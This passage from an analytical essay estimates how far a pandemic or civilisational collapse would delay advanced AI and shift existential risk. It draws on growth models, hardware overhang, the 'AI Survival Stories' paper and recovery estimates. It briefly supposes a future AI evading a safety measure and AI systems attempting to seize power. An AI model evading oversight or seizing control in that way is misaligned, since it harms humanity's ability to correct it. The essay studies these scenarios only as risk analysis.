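growth rate of *A* = α*N*^λ*A*^(−β).

*A* is the stock of ideas, *N* is the population and α is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra people help. If λ is 1, twice as many people find ideas twice as fast, and if λ is below 1, people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Jones draws on case studies that give a β of about 3 if λ is 1, or about 2 if λ is 3/4.

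Suppose humanity is ten years from the ideas it needs for advanced AI, and the population would stay constant without a catastrophe. In this model, the time needed to reach any given stock of ideas is proportional to 1/*N*^λ. β does not affect the comparison, because the remaining ideas are equally hard to find whether or not the catastrophe happens.

If a tenth of humanity dies and λ is 1, the ten years become 10/0.9, or about 11.1, a delay of 13 months. With λ at 3/4, the delay is 10 months. If half of humanity dies, the delay is between 7 and 10 years, depending on λ.

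The delay is also shorter when advanced AI is closer. If advanced AI were two years away, losing a tenth of humanity would postpone it by less than three months. That loss alone would cause a five-year delay only if advanced AI were at least 45 years away. A five-year delay in the running example therefore requires other damage, such as a long breakdown in chip supply or investment.

Jones wrote the model to study populations that shrink slowly because of low birth rates, and it leaves out the chaos that a sudden loss would bring. But AI researchers are a tiny share of the population, and companies could recruit replacements from other fields. In the model, a population that falls once and then stays constant keeps finding ideas, though more slowly. If the population instead shrinks by 1% a year forever, Jones calculates that income per person levels off at 60–90% above its present level.

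### When AI does the research

By late 2026, AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. They don't fall ill, so a pandemic would remove a smaller part of the research effort than it would have in 2020. If AI supplied half of the effort and kept running, losing a tenth of humanity would reduce total effort by 5%. With λ at 1 and AI ten years away, the delay would fall from 13 months to about 6.

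This calculation assumes that AI can stand in for people at every task. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that it can't yet. A computer can do a calculation almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which calculation to do or which hypothesis to test. He calls the tasks that still need people "weak links" because they limit the output of the whole process. If a pandemic killed the people who do them, large numbers of AI systems doing research might have little useful work.

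Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much weak links matter. In Jones and Tonetti's model (*Past Automation and Future A.I*, 2026), automating research produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, but weak links delay explosive growth by decades, even when machines eventually do every task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) notes that output is only 4% higher by 2040 in this model, and traces much of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. But the forecast covers the whole economy, and AI companies have automated their own work much faster than most industries. Inside those companies, the loss of people probably matters less each year. It still matters in the factories and power stations they depend on, where people do most of the physical work. As AI takes over research, the delay from a mass-casualty event will depend less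 on how many researchers survive and more on whether chips and electricity remain available.

If a tenth of nurses, drivers and engineers died, the shortage of workers would also lead employers to pay more for AI that could do some of the work. Low interest rates, which have followed past pandemics, would make data centres cheaper to finance. But these changes appear to have been slow in the past. In the estimates by Jordà and colleagues, British wages were less than 4% above the expected level ten years after a pandemic, and European interest rates had hardly moved. A modern economy might adjust faster, especially since employers could use AI systems that already exist. But there would also be a tenth fewer customers, and frightened investors might not lend at any interest rate.

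### Why the lasting delay can be shorter than the interruption

Training compute grows so quickly that developers could soon make up for a one-time loss of chips. Suppose a catastrophe destroyed half of all AI chips and growth then resumed at fourfold a year. Developers would regain their old level in six months and remain six months behind their previous trend. Losing 90% of the chips would put them about 20 months behind. A delay of many years would therefore require growth to stay slow after the catastrophe.

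An interruption may also leave a hardware overhang, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* describes as an abundance of cheap and powerful hardware for running AI. If nobody trains large models for a while but chips keep improving, developers can make a large jump when they start again.

For example, suppose that all large training runs stop for two years, and that training compute normally grows fourfold a year through 2.4-fold growth in spending and a 1.7-fold fall in the price of computing. These numbers are illustrative but close to the estimates above. After two years, the old budget buys about 2.8 times as much compute as before. Without the interruption, training compute would have grown 16-fold. The remaining gap is a factor of nearly 6, which is a lasting delay of about 15 months at the normal growth rate. The delay would be shorter if researchers also found better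 algorithms during the stop, or if investors immediately brought spending back to its earlier path.

There may be a precedent. Epoch AI suggests that before about 2018, AI experiments used little of the available computing power. When developers realised that larger models worked better, they could scale up quickly, until they needed dedicated clusters and better chips. Epoch is not confident in this explanation.

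The overhang argument works best for a deliberate ban on large training runs, which would leave chip factories open. A pandemic would disrupt factories as well as laboratories, and perhaps factories more. If chip production stopped too, there would be little overhang, because existing chips would wear out and not be replaced. The overhang would be largest if the catastrophe closed offices or frightened investors but spared the factories. Deaths alone would create a small overhang, since the loss of a tenth of all researchers would leave each survivor with about 11% more computing power.

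An overhang also makes any remaining delay less useful for safety work. The extra years would come before the jump, and researchers would then have less time with each new generation of AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that cheap hardware would let more organisations build superintelligent AI, including small ones that could not afford a safety team.

### How the delay grows with the death toll

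The table applies this evidence to four death tolls, assuming advanced AI would otherwise arrive in ten years. The third column comes from the population formula. The fourth is a rough judgement that also allows for damage to trade, investment and chip supply, and for efforts to catch up.

| Share of humanity killed | Nearest evidence | Delay from lost people alone | Plausible lasting delay | Confidence |
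|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | COVID-19 | 3–4 days | None to 6 months | Fairly high |
| 10% | 1918 influenza (milder), Black Death (deadlier) | 10–13 months | A few months to 5 years | Low |
| 50% | Black Death, in a farming economy | 7–10 years | 5 years to several decades | Very low |
| 99% | None | 300–1,000 years | Many decades, centuries or forever | High that it would be long, very low about its length |

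For an event that kills 10% of people, a five-year delay is near the top of the range, and one or two years seems more likely. A five-year delay would require a long failure of the chip industry or of investment. A delay of one or two years lowers total risk in the running example by 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for five years. AI progress could also speed up slightly if governments turn to AI to replace lost workers. If AI is much less than ten years away, the delay would probably be shorter, because developers would already have most of the chips and ideas they need.

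As the death toll rises from 10% to 50% of the population, the delay could grow much faster than the number of deaths. Suppose that chip production needs 20 suppliers that nobody can quickly replace. If each independently has a 99% chance of staying open, there is an 82% chance that all of them do. If each has a 90% chance, the figure drops to 12%. These are the chances of avoiding any interruption, and the industry could still recover from one if survivors reopened closed factories or found substitutes. But with half of all specialists dead, survivors might have to rebuild several industries at once, each of which would need products from the others.

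A catastrophe that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million survivors, scattered across the world and occupied with finding food. Advanced AI development would almost certainly stop, and existing chips would fail long before anyone could make new ones. The population formula's estimate of a 300 to 1,000 year delay means little here, because it assumes that survivors keep their knowledge and continue doing research. The length of the delay would depend on whether civilisation recovered at all.

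## How a catastrophe changes the conditions in which AI is built

The gain from a five-year delay in the running example assumes that *m*, the multiplier on AI risk for changed conditions, is 1. *m* is above 1 if the survivors are poorer, more hostile or less competent, and below 1 if they are more careful or more united.

### How small a change cancels the gain

With a five-year delay, total risk returns to its original 20% when

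0.005 + 0.995 × 0.18 × *m* = 0.20,

which gives an *m* of about 1.09. AI risk is then 19.6% instead of 18%. A pandemic that made AI development about 9% more dangerous would therefore cancel the whole benefit of the delay. If the delay is only two years, which is more likely for a pandemic of this size, an *m* of 1.03 is enough. All the values of *m* in the table are illustrative.

| *m* | Total risk after a 5-year delay | Total risk after a 2-year delay |
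|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 16.6% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 18.4% | 19.4% |
| 1.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% |
| 1.25 | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| 1.5 | 27.4% | 28.9% |

Nobody knows what the aftermath would be like, so *m* has to be an average over the possibilities, and an unlikely but severe effect can dominate it. Suppose that, apart from delaying AI, the pandemic's only possible effect is an arms race that would raise AI risk by half. An 18% chance of the race would cancel the gain from a five-year delay, and a 7% chance would cancel the gain from a two-year delay.

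No one has measured *m*, and no available evidence could distinguish a value of 1.00 from one of 1.05. Researchers can only examine how a catastrophe might raise or lower it.

### War and arms races

Tomasik's main worry is war. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he argues that AI will turn out better if rival groups compromise and build it cautiously than if each rushes to build whatever works first. He guessed that a future with such a race might be worse than a cautious one by 10%, 50%, 100% or even 1,000%. These figures describe how bad the future would be, mainly in suffering, so they are not estimates of *m*. But if AI risk rose by even 10%, that would cancel the gain from five years' delay.

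Tomasik's evidence comes from nuclear weapons. During the Second World War, the United States ran the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 130,000 people and cost about $26 billion in 2013 prices. Germany also worked on a bomb but never finished it. The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China built theirs during the Cold War. Tomasik traces India's programme to its conflict with China, Pakistan's to the harsh terms it had to accept after its 1971 war with India, and Israel's to its conflicts with neighbouring countries. He thinks war generally makes governments invest heavily in technology and willing to take risks to get it first, and leaves too much hostility for them to cooperate.

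These cases support the claim that conflict leads to weapons races, but not the claim that pandemics lead to conflict, which the argument also depends on. Tomasik thinks any large catastrophe would probably make war more likely, but gives no comparable list of examples. The 1918 influenza didn't cause the war it broke out in, which had begun four years earlier. When the catastrophe is itself a war, the argument doesn't depend on this extra step, so *m* is probably higher for a nuclear war than for a pandemic that kills as many people.

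Tomasik also expected governments to build or at least control advanced AI. Companies have built the leading systems so far, though he thought fierce competition between companies could be dangerous too. A frightened government might take over their work, which would affect both *m* and the length of the delay. He expected a new cold war to speed up AI, much as the Space Race led to a boom in science education. If the pandemic caused no delay and *m* were 1.25, total risk in the running example would rise from 20% to 25%.

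### Weaker institutions and lost expertise

Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy made a broader case in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). He argued that nobody knows why science, technology and social conditions have improved so quickly in the last few centuries, so nobody can be confident that the improvement would survive the deaths of hundreds of millions of people. He was responding to people who thought that only extinction mattered for the long-run future, because humanity would recover from anything less.

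He thought scientific progress probably depends on experienced scientists, students who learn from them in person, inventors who can apply the results, and supporting institutions. Because innovative science is concentrated in a few places, the damage to it would depend heavily on where the catastrophe struck. Social progress might also stall or reverse. Authoritarian governments could gain power relative to open societies, and the long decline in wars between states could end. He cited the Soviet Union as an example of what hostile states do with science, since it employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme.

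Beckstead applied this to AI. He thought a superintelligent AI would be much more likely to have the wrong goals if less capable and less thoughtful scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world. He thought this danger outweighed the benefit of delay, for a reason that doesn't depend on any particular forecast. Preparing for a technology decades ahead is hard because people don't yet know what work it will need, and much of the preparation gets easier as the technology approaches. But good institutions and capable people are useful whatever the technology turns out to be like. In the equation's terms, he expected a catastrophe to do more harm through *m* than good through *a*.

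Safety researchers no longer have to prepare so far ahead, and Beckstead's argument about institutions depends on how well the world is doing now. He thought that civilisation on its current course would probably be reasonably well prepared, which left more room for things to get worse than to get better. Someone who thinks that AI companies are already behaving recklessly has less reason to expect a disruption to make things worse. AI risk also can't exceed 100%, so if it is already 90%, *m*, the factor by which a catastrophe multiplies that risk, can't be higher than about 1.11, but it could be much lower.

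The loss of safety researchers is easier to quantify. If a tenth of them die and the work slows in proportion, AI risk falls by 0.36 points a year instead of 0.4, and total risk after five years is 18.6%, only slightly higher than the 18.4% without that loss. But if the survivors spend two of the five years on other things, total risk is 19.2%, and half the gain is lost. If safety work stops for the whole delay, total risk is 20.4%, higher than without the pandemic.

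An interruption of that kind is plausible because people in an emergency have less attention for other problems. Tomasik argues that people living in hardship or fear have less energy for others' suffering. According to the historian Michael Bresalier, the countries fighting in 1918 put winning the war ahead of controlling influenza. Governments that neglect a disease killing their own citizens could also neglect a danger that has not yet killed anyone. AI companies kept working through COVID-19 and might do so in another catastrophe, with fewer officials available to supervise them.

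Officials would also need the public to believe them. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2020), four years of fighting and propaganda had destroyed people's trust in information from the authorities by 1918, and fear of influenza led people to stigmatise others. AI safety rules depend on similar trust, because most people can't judge for themselves whether a system is dangerous.

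### How a catastrophe might help

In the equation, *a* already includes the extra years of technical work, so time to reflect lowers *m* only if it improves something else, such as laws, public understanding or relations between countries. One reader of Beckstead's analysis thought it might, because institutions improved a great deal over the last few centuries and might improve further if dangerous technology came later. Beckstead agreed this was possible but saw no reason to expect a catastrophe to slow technology more than it slowed social progress. Five years is also a short time for institutions to improve, and the survivors would spend part of it repairing the ones they had.

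Another reader pointed out that the Black Death is usually thought to have helped survivors in Western Europe socially as well as economically, and that serfdom nearly disappeared there afterward. Beckstead answered that rapid progress had not yet begun in the fourteenth century, so the plague could not have interrupted it.

A disaster might also unite people against a shared enemy. Tomasik cites the Robbers Cave study of 1954, in which two hostile groups of boys at a summer camp began cooperating once they faced problems they could only solve together. He also mentions that countries founded the United Nations after the Second World War to prevent another world war. If a pandemic led rival governments to build similar institutions, the governments might later use those institutions to reach agreements on AI.

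But the boys had no reason to suspect each other of causing their problems, and nothing to gain by leaving them unsolved. In 1918, by contrast, military planners on both sides thought secrecy about the influenza could help them, so even allied countries shared little medical information about it, according to Bresalier. An engineered pandemic would be worse for cooperation, because people would look for someone to blame and would probably see another country, rather than the virus, as the enemy. Tomasik himself calls the idea of a shared enemy extremely speculative. He thinks one harm more often leads to further harms than protects against them, and notes that the First World War led to the Second.

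### Whether disasters teach caution

The most popular argument for an *m* below 1 is that survivors would be more careful with dangerous technology. COVID-19 is the best recent test of whether disasters have this effect.

In 2020, Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, used COVID-19 to examine the common hope that if AI improves gradually, people will be able to learn from smaller problems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. She pointed out that people had all three opportunities with COVID-19 and that most institutions wasted them. Governments had dealt with SARS, a related disease, but did not adapt what they had learned to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or prepare enough tests. As late as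 March 2020, many people still dismissed the disease as no worse than flu.

One reader objected that most governments acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if warning signs appeared years ahead. Krakovna later added that governments generally responded faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. So institutions may well get better with practice, at least at handling warnings like those they have already had.

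Even after COVID-19, gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more infectious, was continuing largely unrestricted around the world in August 2025. Experts disagree about whether a laboratory leak caused the pandemic. *Will there be warning shots?*, published on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that calls for an end to the race towards superintelligence, argues that even a small chance that the research had killed millions of people was sufficient reason to ban it. Few scientists do the riskiest work, and its benefits so far have been negligible. The United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, but the subject had also become more political, which may have made a ban harder to achieve than before the pandemic.

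The evidence from the 1918 influenza is mixed. MacAskill doubts that it left anyone better prepared for COVID-19. A reader replied that earlier epidemics probably improved the response to COVID-19, citing the rapid development of vaccines. The science journalist Laura Spinney said on a World Economic Forum podcast (2020) that people tend to forget pandemics and then panic when the next one comes, but that the 1918 influenza helped to bring about public health systems. The BMJ's *The covid-19 pandemic one year on* (2021) attributes the better preparation in 2020 to higher living standards and modern medicine, which might have come about without the influenza.

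Even if the reader is right about vaccines, they are weak evidence for the argument about AI. Vaccine research made people better at responding to a disease, but the argument for a lower *m* depends on people becoming more reluctant to build something dangerous. People mostly did not hold back on gain-of-function research, even though COVID-19 gave them a reason to.

The argument also depends on people applying what they learned from a disease to a completely different technology. Beckstead thought this rarely happens. People often cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for better protection against pandemics, but it did much less to prepare anyone for nuclear weapons. He added that failures of cooperation have contributed to many terrible wars, which don't seem to have made countries better at cooperating on climate change.

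### Accidents caused by AI

A disaster caused by AI would be much more directly connected to the rules for AI. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines how such a disaster might save humanity. The paper starts from a two-step argument for catastrophe: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and the paper describes four ways this could happen, which it calls survival stories. The table also shows the chance that an imaginary person who puts most hope in alignment gives to each story, assuming the earlier ones have failed.

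| Survival story | What happens | Illustrative chance |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make it powerful enough | 20% |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity | 50% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that would destroy humanity | 40% |

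Humanity perishes only if all four stories fail, so the chance of destruction is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%. If each story had a 50% chance of failing, the result would be about 6%. The definition of destruction used here covers a few thousand years and includes near-extinction and people losing the ability to make meaningful choices.

A lasting ban faces three obstacles. People disagree about whether AI is dangerous, companies and governments expect large rewards from it, and anyone who stops alone lets rivals get ahead. An accident could convince people of the danger. It could also help rivals coordinate by making one capability the obvious thing for everyone to ban.

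Cappelen and his co-authors illustrate the effect with an imagined AI system that could destroy a small city in 2030. A safety measure stops it, so nobody is alarmed and development continues. Ten years later, a stronger system evades the same measure and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, people might have banned further research in time.

If an accident raised the chance of a ban from 20% to 30% and changed nothing else, the 21.6% would fall to 18.9%, so *m* would be 0.875. In the running example, that would lower total risk more than a five-year delay would.

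But not every accident would have this effect. Cappelen and colleagues think the accident would have to be large and clearly caused by AI, and the system responsible would have to be hard to fix. Larger accidents are more likely to lead to a ban but less likely to happen. They cite as precedents the Hindenburg disaster, which ended the development of airships, and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which made reactors much harder to build. But air pollution kills about 7 million people a year and car accidents kill more than a million, and neither has led to a general ban on the machines responsible. No ban that followed an accident has lasted close to a thousand years, as a ban on dangerous AI might have to.

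*Will there be warning shots?* adds that an AI capable of killing everyone would probably not make a clumsy attempt first. An accident that people survived would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could argue that the solution was to build a more intelligent one.

### Dangers that build up without a warning

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh questions whether a useful accident would happen. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), she uses Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which come from one sudden, large event, and accumulative risks, in which many connected systems gradually become more fragile until a shock makes them fail together. AI could create an accumulative risk if governments, banks and armies all came to depend on it without proper safeguards.

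Vredenburgh's model is a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until reserves fell below a critical level. If AI risk builds up in the same way, there may be no serious accident before the final one. Vredenburgh recommends watching for fragility directly, as central banks do when they test whether banks could survive a sudden shock.

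She does not expect politicians to impose a ban through reasoning alone, either. Each decision to use a slightly better AI system brings a clear benefit and adds very little danger, so a rule against serious risks may never apply to any single decision, even when the decisions together are very dangerous. For decisive risks, she agrees that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban than reasoning is, though she has moral objections to relying on an accident.

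Her financial example also partly supports the other side. Central banks widely adopted these tests after a crisis the world survived, so a slowly accumulating danger produced a warning, though a late and expensive one. Her objection is decisive only if the first visible failure is too large to recover from, and nobody knows how often that would be true of AI.

### Why an unrelated pandemic would lead to a ban

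The imagined pandemic meets only one of the conditions that Cappelen and colleagues set, the one about size. It would frighten people, but AI would not be its cause, and rivals would have no dangerous AI capability to single out for a ban. The connection to AI would be closer if AI had helped someone engineer the virus, but investigators might never prove that it had. They have not settled the origin of COVID-19, and an engineered virus may carry no sign of how its makers designed it.

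A pandemic could still lead to a ban if politicians who already wanted one used the opportunity. *Will there be warning shots?* gives the example of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States then overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unconnected with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Emergency powers would make it easier to shut down data centres, but officials who wanted to speed up AI development could use the same powers. They would have a more obvious argument, since AI could help design vaccines and replace lost workers.

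A catastrophic pandemic might slightly raise the chance of a ban on AI, or lower it. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban even on gain-of-function research, which is much more closely connected to pandemics than AI is. A pandemic could also reduce the chance of alignment through the loss of researchers, money and trust. If that chance fell from 50% to 45% in the survival-stories calculation, *m* would be 1.1, enough to cancel the gain from a five-year delay. The chance of a ban would have to rise from 20% to about 27% to make up for this.

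## Collapse, recovery and facing the same danger twice

The imagined pandemic kills a tenth of humanity but leaves most industry, governments and laboratories working. A far deadlier event might destroy all of these, and regaining today's technology could then take centuries. Unlike a short delay, such a setback might be permanent, and nobody would do safety research while it lasted. If the collapse came after people had built superintelligent AI safely, their descendants would have to build it safely again.

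### Whether collapse would lead to extinction

In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?* (2020), Luisa Rodriguez asked whether the survivors of a collapse would die out within about a generation. She defined collapse as nearly all the world's industrial farming, water, power, transport, communications and government failing together for more than six months, and she considered three catastrophes of increasing severity.

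| Share killed | Other damage | Initial survivors | Survivors after the worst years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 4 billion | 10–100 million, if civilisation collapses at all | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | 800 million | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter, biological weapons | 800,000 | Tens of thousands | Fairly unlikely |

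Between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Leftover food, tools and medicines would keep other survivors alive for a time while they learned to farm or fish. The fewer the survivors, the longer those supplies would last. Rodriguez thinks a group of 100 to 1,000 people has enough genetic diversity to repopulate the world.

Suppose that the 800,000 survivors of the worst case live in 80 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 90% chance of dying out, the highest figure she considers reasonable. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that they all die out is 0.9^80, or about 1 in 5,000. If each group instead has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that they all do is 45%.

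These results depend heavily on the groups' fates being independent. If there were a 10% chance of a winter so severe that no group could survive it, the chance of extinction would be at least 10%, however many groups there were. Rodriguez accepts that shared dangers would raise her figures, but expects survivors to be too scattered for one drought or epidemic to reach them all. She guesses that the number of survivors would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 before extinction became more likely than not.

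Some readers thought her too pessimistic and others too optimistic. One argued that losing half of humanity would not cause a collapse, because farming is only about 5% of the world economy, and the survivors would need half as much food and could keep the better half of the farms, oil wells and power stations. Another replied that fear of infection might keep people away from work even if enough of them survived to do it.

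A third reader worried about war, since survivors might regain access to the most destructive weapons before they rebuilt the governments and treaties that used to restrain their use. Rodriguez expected violence to subside once there was enough food for everyone, but people who had lost most of their families might also fight for revenge. She spent no more than about ten hours on any of these topics, so her estimates are informed guesses.

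### Whether survivors could rebuild

Humanity could also survive and never regain modern technology. In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation?*, Rodriguez (2022) considered a pessimistic case in which people lose both industry and farming and return to hunting and gathering. She had written the draft by April 2020 and published it with a warning that parts were probably wrong.

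Rodriguez expects farming to return quickly, because people invented it separately in several regions once the climate had settled after the last ice age. The return of industry is harder to predict because industry began only once. Scholars disagree about whether ancient Rome or Song-dynasty China came close to an industrial revolution, and therefore about how lucky eighteenth-century Britain was to have one. She put the expected time from farming to industry at 10,000 years, or 90,000 years if Britain was very lucky.

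She then estimated how much faster a second attempt would go.

| Influence on recovery | Change in speed |
|---|---|
| Used-up resources, set against leftover materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Books and surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Inherited institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these factors make recovery roughly 3 to 90 times faster, so it would take 100 to 3,700 years, or 1,000 to 33,000 years in the pessimistic version. Most of the gain comes from institutions and values, and she calls the estimate of their effect very speculative. Without that effect, the range of 100 to 3,700 years becomes about 1,100 to 18,000 years.

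Even a recovery that slow might come before a natural disaster wiped out the survivors. Ord and two colleagues estimated that the chance of natural causes wiping out humanity is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have existed. Rodriguez used this estimate to put the chance of recovery between 97% and 99.99%. MacAskill's estimate is similar, at well over 95% even if only 8 million people survived. But Rodriguez's calculation treats natural disasters as the only obstacle. It assumes that people would recover if they had long enough, which sceptics doubt.

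By the time Rodriguez published the draft, she had become somewhat more pessimistic, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years. Wiblin and Harris (2021), in *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all*, report her best guess that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Population could return much sooner, since at the 1960s growth rate of about 2.2% a year, humanity would make up a 90% loss in roughly a century.

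### Used-up coal, oil and ores

In the 2011 LessWrong discussion, one participant feared that survivors would lack the easily reached coal and oil that their predecessors had burned. Rodriguez replies mainly by pointing to coal that miners can reach without advanced technology. In 2018, one surface mine in the United States, North Antelope Rochelle, produced about 100 million tons of it, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal, which is renewable and burns hotter than coal, but they would need large forests.

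Metals might be easier to get than they were the first time, because abandoned cities would contain huge amounts of scrap. Sulphur, which the chemical industry depends on, would be harder to get. Miners have already taken most of the sulphur in accessible volcanic deposits, and extracting it from other minerals requires more knowledge of chemistry.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks used-up resources would matter little to recovery, because past growth rates don't seem to have depended much on resources. He expects humanity to regain its present population and productivity within 20,000 years. Tomasik quotes him in the essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk and answers that growth may still stop below some minimum level of resources, since a society with none could not grow. He leans towards thinking people would find a way to recover, but isn't confident.

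The evidence suggests that shortages would slow a first recovery rather than prevent it, but this is less clear after several collapses. Rodriguez thinks there may be enough resources for one recovery or even a few, but doubts there would be enough for many. Each further decade of mining before a collapse leaves less for survivors, unless the economy has switched to renewable energy by then.

Lost skills could be as serious as lost fuel. Builders had mostly forgotten how to make concrete until 1824, even though the Pantheon and the Colosseum were still standing. Books should make such losses rarer, and in a dry climate they can last for centuries. Of the world's 2.6 million libraries, Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war.

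Survivors might also reject technology, especially if it had caused the collapse. Rodriguez doubts that this would last, because every group would have to agree or some government would have to control them all. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, she cites Japan, which resisted foreign technology for a long time but modernised rapidly after seeing the warships of countries that had not rejected technology.

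### The risk of a second attempt

MacAskill's model concerns a setback that comes after humanity has built superintelligent AI and survived. The cause might be a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a failed attempt by AI systems to seize power. He published it as a draft, written largely with AI in about a day, and asked readers to criticise it.

Let *p* be the probability of existential catastrophe during the first attempt to reach safety, and *q* the probability of a catastrophic setback if humanity survives that attempt. If there is at most one setback and the second attempt is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

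*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

The second term is the rerun risk, the chance that humanity survives, suffers a setback and then perishes on the second attempt. MacAskill sets *p* at Ord's total of about 17% and supposes that *q* is 10%. Rerun risk is then 0.83 × 0.1 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, which brings the total to 18.4%.

The effect can be proportionally much larger for a single cause. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a nuclear war causes a setback after superintelligence arrives, and a 10% risk of existential catastrophe in the second attempt. That adds 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 percentage points, which raises nuclear war's contribution from Ord's estimate of 0.1% to about 0.6%.

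If setbacks can happen repeatedly, each one returns humanity to the start. The eventual risk *E* is therefore *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*, which gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

With the same numbers, *E* is about 18.5%, hardly more than with a single setback. If *q* were 50%, *E* would be 29%. Lowering *p* usually helps more than lowering *q*, because *p* applies to every attempt, while *q* only affects how many extra attempts there are. When *p* is 17% and *q* is 10%, cutting *p* by one percentage point reduces *E* about six times as much as cutting *q* by one point.

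The 10% for *q* is an assumption, and one reader thought it too high. AI systems and robots don't catch diseases or depend on farms, and a few surviving machines could preserve expertise in almost every field. MacAskill expects a less orderly world, in which several rivals control superintelligent AI and the AI makes some weapons cheaper before people have built defences against them.

Another reader noticed that the draft counted the first attempt as finished only when humanity had both safe superintelligence and reasonably good global governance, by which point a collapse would be unlikely. MacAskill agreed that the first attempt should end when people have solved alignment, and said that such shifts in meaning were one of the most annoying faults of AI-written drafts. A third reader objected to the 100-year threshold. People may have to repeat the dangerous period after a much shorter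 setback if the collapse destroys every aligned AI, and a longer setback might not matter if some of those systems survive.

### Before or after advanced AI

By contrast, a collapse before advanced AI is built postpones the danger without adding a second attempt. In the running example, building AI carries a 20% risk. People who have not yet built it face that risk whether or not civilisation collapses. Once they have built it safely, the risk is behind them, and a setback would make them face it again.

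Researchers can keep working on safety during a five-year delay, but five centuries of subsistence farming would produce no alignment research. Background risk would also be far below 0.1% a year, because most of it comes from technology the survivors would not have. At Ord and his colleagues' upper limit for natural extinction, the total risk over a thousand years would be only about 0.1%.

The length of the setback therefore matters less than whether people recover and how well they then handle AI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance that the survivors die out or never recover, and that the next society faces the same 20% risk from AI. Total risk is then

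0.03 + 0.97 × 0.20 ≈ 22.4%.

To bring the total back to 20%, the next society would have to reduce its AI risk to about 17.5%. That is possible, but only with better institutions or better research after the recovery, because the delay itself would not lower the risk.

A collapse before AI would also make humanity face dangers it has already survived once, such as the nuclear standoffs in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example of a return to 1924. The arrival of safe AI is not a sharp dividing line, either. MacAskill accepts that a catastrophe would also do great harm if it struck when people had solved half of the alignment problem.

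### Chance or ignorance

In MacAskill's simplest model, the second attempt has the same risk as the first. A commenter challenged this by comparing a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, though nobody knows which. Before the first toss, each coin has a one-half chance of landing heads. If both land heads, only the fair coin could land tails on the next toss.

Alignment may be like the second coin. Perhaps it is easy enough that any competent attempt succeeds, or so hard that every attempt fails, and the 20% only reflects our ignorance of which is true. If so, a civilisation that has succeeded once has learned that alignment is easy, and a second attempt adds no risk. A second attempt adds risk only if the outcome depends on real chance, meaning that it could turn out differently under the same conditions.

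The truth could also lie between these extremes. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy, with a 5% risk of catastrophe in each attempt, and a 20% chance that it is hard, with an 80% risk. The average risk in the first attempt is

0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 20%.

The probability that alignment is easy and humanity survives is 0.8 × 0.95, or 76%. The probability that it is hard and humanity survives is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. Among all the cases in which humanity survives, alignment is therefore easy in 76 out of 80, or 95%. The risk in a second attempt is

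0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.8 ≈ 8.8%,

less than half of the original 20%. The table compares this mixture with the two extremes, assuming a 10% chance of a setback.

| What the first 20% consists of | Risk in a second attempt | Rerun risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone: 20% in every attempt | 20% | 1.6 points |
| A mixture: 5% if easy, 80% if hard | 8.8% | 0.7 points |
| Ignorance alone: 0% if easy, 100% if hard | 0% | None |

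In general, the risk in a second attempt after a first success is *p* − *V*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the risk in the first attempt and *V* is the variance of the risk across the possible levels of difficulty. A first success therefore lowers the estimated risk more when the risk varies more across those levels.

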